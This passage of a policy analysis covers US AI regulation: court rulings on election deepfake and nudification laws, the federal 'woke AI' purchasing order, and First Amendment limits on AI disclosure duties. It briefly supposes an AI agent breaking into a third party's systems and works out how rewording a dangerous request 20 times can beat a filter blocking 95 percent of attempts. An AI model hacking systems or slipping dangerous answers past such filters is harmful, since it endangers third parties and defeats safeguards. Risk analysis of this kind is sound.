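According to *Mapping AI Policy*, more than half of US states have laws that ban deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require a disclaimer on it. These laws have had the most trouble in court.

| Law | What it does | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | lets officials and recipients sue over deceptive election media | injunction for the plaintiffs, August 2025 | free speech and vagueness |
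| California AB 2655 | makes large platforms remove reported deepfakes of candidates | injunction, August 2025; state has appealed | conflict with federal law on platforms |
| Hawaii Act 191 | restricts deceptive election media without a disclaimer | permanent injunction, January 2026 | free speech |
| Minnesota election law | makes it a crime to share some deepfakes near an election | one challenge failed, December 2025 | the platform could not show that the law threatened it |
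| Minnesota nudification law | bans tools that undress people in photos | on hold since October 2, 2026 | appeals court gave no reasons |

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement in 2024. He and others challenged California's AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections. He cited the 2024 robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home. But he found several faults in the law.

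The law applied only to certain political subjects, and only to fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. A fake that made a candidate look heroic was legal. The law also set looser rules for broadcasters and candidates than for ordinary people. Because of these distinctions, the state had to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and it couldn't. The disclaimer required on satire was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris parody was illegal, the lawyer took no position.

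The ruling suggests that a legislature could write a narrower law covering false statements about when, where or how to vote, or lies that actually intimidate voters or stop them from voting. The law could also limit the right to sue to candidates harmed by the fake, excluding angry viewers. Such a law would have covered the New Hampshire robocalls but not the Harris parody.

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It required large platforms to remove reported deepfakes within 72 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. In his *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not decide whether it also violated free speech rights.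 MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California asked an appeals court in January 2026 to reinstate the law, and no decision appears to have followed by early December. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal duty is easier to defend because Congress, unlike the states, can make exceptions to Section 230. But the Act's removal section doesn't mention Section 230, so a platform could still try to rely on its protection.

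Judge Shanlyn Park ruled that Hawaii's election deepfake law, Act 191, discriminated by content and speaker (Bloomberg Government, *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*, 2026). She also objected that the law punished a risk of harm, which officials would assess using their own "value judgments and biases" (Fox News, *Babylon Bee touts legal win*). An official could easily see more risk in a fake that hurt a political ally.

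Minnesota's law on political deepfakes has survived so far, but no court has upheld it on the merits. It applies within 90 days of an election or party convention, and only to people who know the material is fake and intend to harm a candidate or influence the result. X argued that Section 230 overrode the law. Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that argument because X had not shown that it had ever spread deepfakes with the required intent or faced prosecution, according to Bloomberg Law's *X's Preemption Claim on Minnesota Political Deepfakes Law Fails*. X's free-speech claim remained undecided.

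The nudification law also remains unsettled. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it while xAI's lawsuit continued. He found that the company had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later. Four weeks later, an appeals court put the law on hold with a one-sentence order, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The order doesn't show whether the judges thought the law went too far or only wanted to prevent harm to xAI during the appeal.

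The laws may also have targeted a smaller problem than legislators feared. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and found that half involved no intent to deceive. They argued that in most of the others, people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

### Political requirements on models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and that are ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

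The order responds to a real failure in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of historical figures with the wrong race or sex because its developers had pushed it towards diversity. A government also has a reasonable interest in the accuracy of software it buys. The order governs federal purchases and leaves companies free to sell other models to the public, although they may find it cheaper to make one model for everyone.

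But somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, and this order gives examples from only one side of American politics. An official from another party could keep the text, change the examples and demand different answers. The government's December 2025 guidance reduces this risk somewhat by having agencies enforce the content rule largely through disclosure. It asks vendors mainly for documents, such as model cards and acceptable use policies, and a way for users to report bad answers.

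No published study appears to isolate the order's effect on model answers, but two kinds of research suggest what such requirements can do. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had 10,007 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw most models as leaning left, but saw less slant when the models were instructed to be neutral. Developers can therefore make answers look more balanced fairly easily. The answers may not become more accurate, however, since an answer can seem balanced because it treats a false claim as one side of a debate.

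China has much stricter content rules, issued in 2023, which require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked several models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused to answer about a third, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Some of the difference could come from training data that the state had already censored, rather than from the AI rules. Users of these models outside China get some of the same evasions.

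### The case for content rules

Supporters of content rules can name victims. When classmates share a fake nude image of a student, the student needs it removed within a day. A rule about the image itself is the most direct tool for this kind of harm, and the Michigan experiment suggests that platforms respond to such a rule.

These laws are also popular with both parties. Minnesota's legislators passed the nudification ban by 197 votes to 1, and nearly all states have laws against nonconsensual intimate deepfakes. Broad support makes a law harder to repeal and easier to fund, but courts can still strike it down. A legislature that wants its law to last should define the harm narrowly and avoid asking officials to judge whether political claims are true.

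Victims also have remedies, which vary in strength. If Minnesota's law survives the appeal, victims could claim damages from the company behind the tool. The federal Act lets them get restitution from a convicted offender. It does not give them a right to sue the people who make or share the images, although *Mapping AI Policy* states that it does. If a platform ignores a valid request, the victim's recourse under the Act is to file a complaint with the FTC, which may not act on it.

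## Which tool suits which harm

*Mapping AI Policy* separates policies that prevent a harm from policies that respond to it. Prevention is worth more when the harm is irreversible or happens too fast for anyone to step in. Nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen once someone has read them, whereas a platform can remove a fake nude image within 48 hours. Responding afterwards lets a government see what went wrong before it writes a rule, but victims bear the loss first, and those who can't afford a lawyer may never recover it. Developers pay for prevention and usually pass the cost on to their customers.

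Content rules and the four non-content tools differ in when they act and in six other ways:

| | Content rules | Government expertise | Disclosure | Monitoring | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at | fake images, deception, harmful chatbot replies | dangerous abilities in new models | severe risks that developers know about | surprise at fast progress | harm already under way |
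| When it acts | when a model produces something, or after a complaint | before release or soon after | at release, yearly and after incidents | continuously | planning before, action during |
| What government must know | which outputs are harmful and how to recognise them | how to test a model | whom to cover and what to ask | which measures track danger | who can stop what, and who leads |
| Cost to developers | filters, labels and complaint staff | staff time and early access | paperwork, legal risk and sometimes audits | little, unless they must file regular figures | logs, duty staff and exercises |
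| Effect on lawful speech | direct, through bans and wrongful removals | little, unless officials press for different answers | makes companies speak but leaves users alone | little | none until a shutdown, which cuts off every user |
| Openness to political abuse | high for political content, low for intimate images | moderate, since officials can skew or bury results | low if the same duty covers everyone | low to moderate, through the choice of what to measure | high if emergency powers are broad |
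| Sign that it worked | fewer victims and few wrongful removals | flaws fixed before release | safeguards that improved, and claims outsiders could check | officials warned before an event | less time between detection and containment |

Costs to developers vary more than the table can show. Winter and Bullock expect the measures they favour to impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. That is about right for publishing a safety framework, but early government access can cost much more if it delays a release. If a new model would add $2 billion a year to a company's revenue, a 30-day delay would cost about $164 million in sales. There may be no delay if the government tests the model while the company is still running its own tests.

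### Three harms and five tools

| | Fake intimate image of a private person | Help with building a biological weapon | AI agent that breaks into a third party's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules | do most of the work | stop some casual requests | do almost nothing |
| Government expertise | helps enforcers check filters and platforms | can find the ability before release | can find the ability before release |
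| Disclosure | nothing under the frontier laws | shows which safeguards the developer promises | brings the incident to light, if the legal definition covers it |
| Monitoring | nothing | warns that coming models may be able to help | warns that coming models may be better at hacking |
| Preparedness | nothing | limits an outbreak, however it began | does most of the work once the attack has started |

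Suppose someone makes a fake nude photo of a former partner and posts it. The harm is serious for the victim but far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, and the app probably runs on an image model too small for any frontier law to cover. Emergency plans don't cover a single photo either. A removal duty gets it taken down, and a criminal law can punish the person who posted it. If a company claims to have fixed a "nudify" tool, the state still needs someone with the technical expertise to test whether it can make fake nudes.

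A single filter failure matters much more for biological weapons than for images, because a platform can still remove a picture, but one answer containing pathogen instructions may be enough for an attacker to cause harm. Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests, and an attacker rewords the same request 20 times. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

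A content rule on weapons also has to describe what it bans. A public list of the most dangerous laboratory steps would help the people it was meant to stop, while a vague ban would leave developers to guess what it covers, often without the classified knowledge they need. Government expertise and frontier disclosure work better together. Testers with security clearances can find out what information the model can provide, and they can learn from the developer's framework which safeguards to expect. Neither tool lets officials stop a release, so a government that wants that power also needs a binding rule. None of the five tools controls the physical ingredients. Requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders might do as much good as any rule on models.

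When an AI agent breaks into someone's systems, its output is mostly commands to other computers, so a label for human readers is useless. A ban on attack code would hinder people testing their own defences. A law requiring commercial agents to attach a traceable identifier to the requests they send might help, because a victim would then know which developer to call. Criminals would remove the identifier, so it would help mainly with accidents.

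Responding to this third harm requires both disclosure and preparedness. An incident report achieves little if the office that receives it can't reach anyone with the authority to stop the agent, and a response team that gets no reports from developers has to wait for a victim to notice the damage.

### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply:

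| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | a reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | most laws survive |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | other commercial speech | that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | some laws survive |
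| Strict scrutiny | laws that dictate the content of other speech | that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | few laws survive |

Commercial speech is, roughly, speech connected to a sale, such as an advertisement. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to say in his advertisement that clients who lost might owe court costs. The advertisement had promised that they would owe no legal fees, without mentioning those costs. Lower courts have since used the same lenient test for cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat comes from, although some judges would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements.

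The Supreme Court made the test harder to use in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which discourage abortion, to tell clients about state services, including abortion. The Court struck down the law and refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is controversial. Companies now argue that other disputed subjects should count as controversial too, and they have sometimes won on purely scientific questions. Courts blocked cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because experts disagreed about the risk.

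*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with categories of posts such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these reports were not commercial speech, because companies had to address politically fraught topics in categories the state had chosen. The court found that the reporting requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. It also suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, noted that the court proposed other, narrower reports while admitting that those might be unconstitutional too.

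In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a duty to assess and report how online services might harm children. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes the court's finding that the duty fell "well short" of satisfying strict scrutiny. The reports would have gone to the state in confidence, but the judges did not accept that this took them outside the First Amendment. A frontier law therefore can't avoid a challenge just by sending its reports to an agency.

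### The climate ruling and the suit over training data

The closest recent precedent for frontier laws is about climate change. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that require large companies to report on their emissions and climate risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court treated three duties differently:

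- Companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court called this factual commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and let the duty stand.
- They would also have had to report emissions by suppliers and customers. The court found this too far removed from the company's own business, and probably unconstitutional.
- They would have had to publish reports on how climate change might affect them financially. The court found that this required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, and it was probably unconstitutional too.

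The decision is preliminary, and one of the three judges would have blocked all the emissions reporting. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he reasoned that emissions reports don't become commercial speech just because investors find them useful.

The main lawsuit against an AI disclosure law challenges California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law compels speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* standard. He also warned that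 xAI might still win its free speech claim as the case developed.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of the company and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, filed a brief supporting California on the free-speech claim.

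No suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 appears to have become public by early December. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger all three. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief against xAI, expects California to win, but points out that repeated requests to block AI laws could suspend them unpredictably while models keep improving. The trade-secrets argument threatens the frontier laws less, because they let companies redact such secrets.

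### How a court might treat a frontier framework

No court has yet applied these rulings to SB 53. The likely strength of each duty below is an inference from the closest cases.

| What SB 53 requires | Closest ruling | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| A model's release date, languages and intended uses | training-data summaries, allowed so far | strong |
| An account of how far outside evaluators took part | companies' own emissions, allowed so far | strong |
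| A published safety framework | existing moderation policies, which the court in *X Corp.* suggested a state could require | fairly strong |
| Reports to the state on critical safety incidents | companies' own emissions, allowed so far | fairly strong |
| A summary of the company's catastrophic-risk assessment | climate-risk and child-safety reports, both blocked | weakest |

A company challenging the risk summaries could argue that experts disagree about whether AI might cause a catastrophe, and that the state's definition of catastrophic risk forces it to adopt the state's view. California has a good reply. The climate-risk law required companies to guess about future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, whereas a developer summarises what it found when assessing its own product. SB 53 lets the developer set its own danger thresholds, so it doesn't have to agree with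 the state about what is dangerous. But the act also covers risks from future events that nobody can test directly, and summaries of those risks are harder to defend as factual.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to the product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A drafter could follow this advice by replacing "summarise your assessment of catastrophic risk" with a request for every dangerous-capability test the developer ran, the result, and the threshold the developer had set beforehand. The new wording would be easier to defend in court and would make it harder for companies to report only reassuring results.

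The legislative record also matters. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the judges credited studies in which mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. No comparable estimate exists for frontier disclosure, so a state would do better to stress the public's interest in being informed. California's separate claim that its climate law prevented misleading statements failed for lack of evidence. A legislature making that claim about AI should first collect evidence, such as Zhu's finding that companies did not announce most of the changes that weakened their frameworks.

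Under strict scrutiny, a disclosure law can fail because the state could have regulated the conduct directly, even though direct regulation is the stronger measure. This was one reason the climate-risk law failed, since California could have regulated emissions. A court could similarly tell a state to limit dangerous models instead of making companies write about them. The court in the climate case also suggested that California could produce its own estimates of suppliers' emissions. For AI, a government institute could test models itself and publish the results. This doesn't compel any company to speak, so expertise and monitoring have a firmer legal footing than disclosure.

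Content rules face a greater risk in court when they single out political speech, as the election deepfake cases showed. These limits come from American law, so the EU's disclosure duties do not have to pass the same tests.

### Whether the non-content tools are politically neutral

Supporters of these tools say they are hard to abuse because no official decides what a model may say. But the US testing centre, CAISI, has already begun to assess the political content of models' answers. In July 2025 the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan, to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Two months later CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Much of it concerned performance, cost and security, but the centre also reported that the models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American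 models did.

The finding is plausible, since Pan and Xu independently found that Chinese models often evaded political questions. A government also has good reason to know this before it buys software. But the test covered only one foreign government's claims, and CAISI does not appear to have published a similar test of whether American models repeat false claims that suit the American government. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the rates, because "four times as many" could mean 4 percent against 1 percent or 40 percent against 10 percent. In a fairer test, outsiders would choose claims from several governments, including the American one, and every model would get the same questions.

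The same plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to identify risks. Companies can still test for problems in these areas, but those that follow the guide would have less reason to. Earlier in 2025, Wired reported that NIST had also changed its agreement with outside researchers, dropping mentions of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asking the researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Conservatives can fairly reply that putting diversity and misinformation into the guide was a political choice too. Officials can add risks to the guide or remove them without a vote in Congress.

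The government can also apply pressure through its purchases, as it did with the "woke AI" order and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A developer that wants federal contracts may be reluctant to refuse an evaluation, even if it is formally voluntary. Keeping testers out of purchasing decisions would reduce that pressure, as would requiring agencies to publish their reasons for excluding a supplier.

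Disclosure duties can become partisan when they cover a disputed subject. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems. A senior official said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. Colorado's law requires developers to disclose how they reduce discrimination, and xAI argues that this compels speech, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The frontier laws avoid much of this conflict because they focus on mass casualties and major damage, which neither party wants.

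Policy tools that don't regulate content can still be open to political abuse. The risk depends more on how much discretion officials have, and whether outsiders can see them use it, than on whether the law mentions outputs. Officials have much less room to favour particular companies when every company above a fixed threshold has a duty to publish than when a secret test influences which models reach the market. A narrow ban on fake intimate images is therefore less open to political abuse than the secret federal testing process, even though the ban is a content rule.

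### Whether disclosure takes the place of real limits

LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that on November 12 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development. A disclosure law would not impose such a halt. People who want such limits suspect that companies support disclosure because it is cheap and lets legislators claim to have acted. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Winter and Bullock's claim that their measures barely burden companies strengthens this suspicion, because so light a burden may not change what a developer builds.

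The industry's support is less uniform than this criticism implies. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, and xAI is still fighting a law that requires only summaries of training data. Limits also depend on information, because a regulator can't enforce a ban on dangerous models without knowing what each model can do. The groups suing the companies would also have a stronger case with test results and incident reports.

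The critics' claim that disclosure displaces stricter laws is true of only one of the two earliest state laws, New York's. There, disclosure replaced a ban on unreasonably risky models, although the governor might have vetoed the bill if its sponsors had refused to compromise. In California, Governor Newsom had already vetoed the stricter SB 1047 when he signed SB 53, so the disclosure law did not displace it.

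The risk that disclosure will replace limits is greatest in Congress, where the June draft of the Great American AI Act offered federal disclosure duties in exchange for a freeze on state rules. Legislators who see disclosure as a first step toward limits should look closely at any preemption clause. If a federal law stops states from setting limits and sets none itself, disclosure will take the place of limits even if the law's sponsors didn't intend that.

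### Whether disclosure leads to heavy control

Free-market critics worry instead that an agency that collects reports on AI risks will find problems in them and ask for the power to fix them. Once a law has a compute threshold, a legislature can lower it with a short amendment. Winter and Bullock say they want governments to "prepare to regulate". They also warn about rules that outlast their usefulness, and a critic could apply that warning to the new agencies they propose.

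The most restrictive control under discussion is a government takeover of AI development. Winter and Bullock describe former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that the United States will inevitably bar private companies from working on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. Secure laboratories, cleared specialists and a register of developers would make a takeover easier. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government is more likely to panic. This only partly answers the concern, because preparation can make a takeover more competent without making it less likely.

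Governments have both tightened and loosened their rules so far. Illinois added audits, but New York cut its fines and the federal government abandoned its reporting rule. The most forceful federal action, the restriction of Fable 5, relied on export controls and did not result from a disclosure law.

Legislators can still make escalation harder. They can limit an agency to collecting and publishing information, and require a new vote before it can block or withdraw a model. They can also give reporting duties an expiry date, so that the legislature must decide whether the reports were worth having. They should not give the testing institute one, because it would then struggle to recruit.
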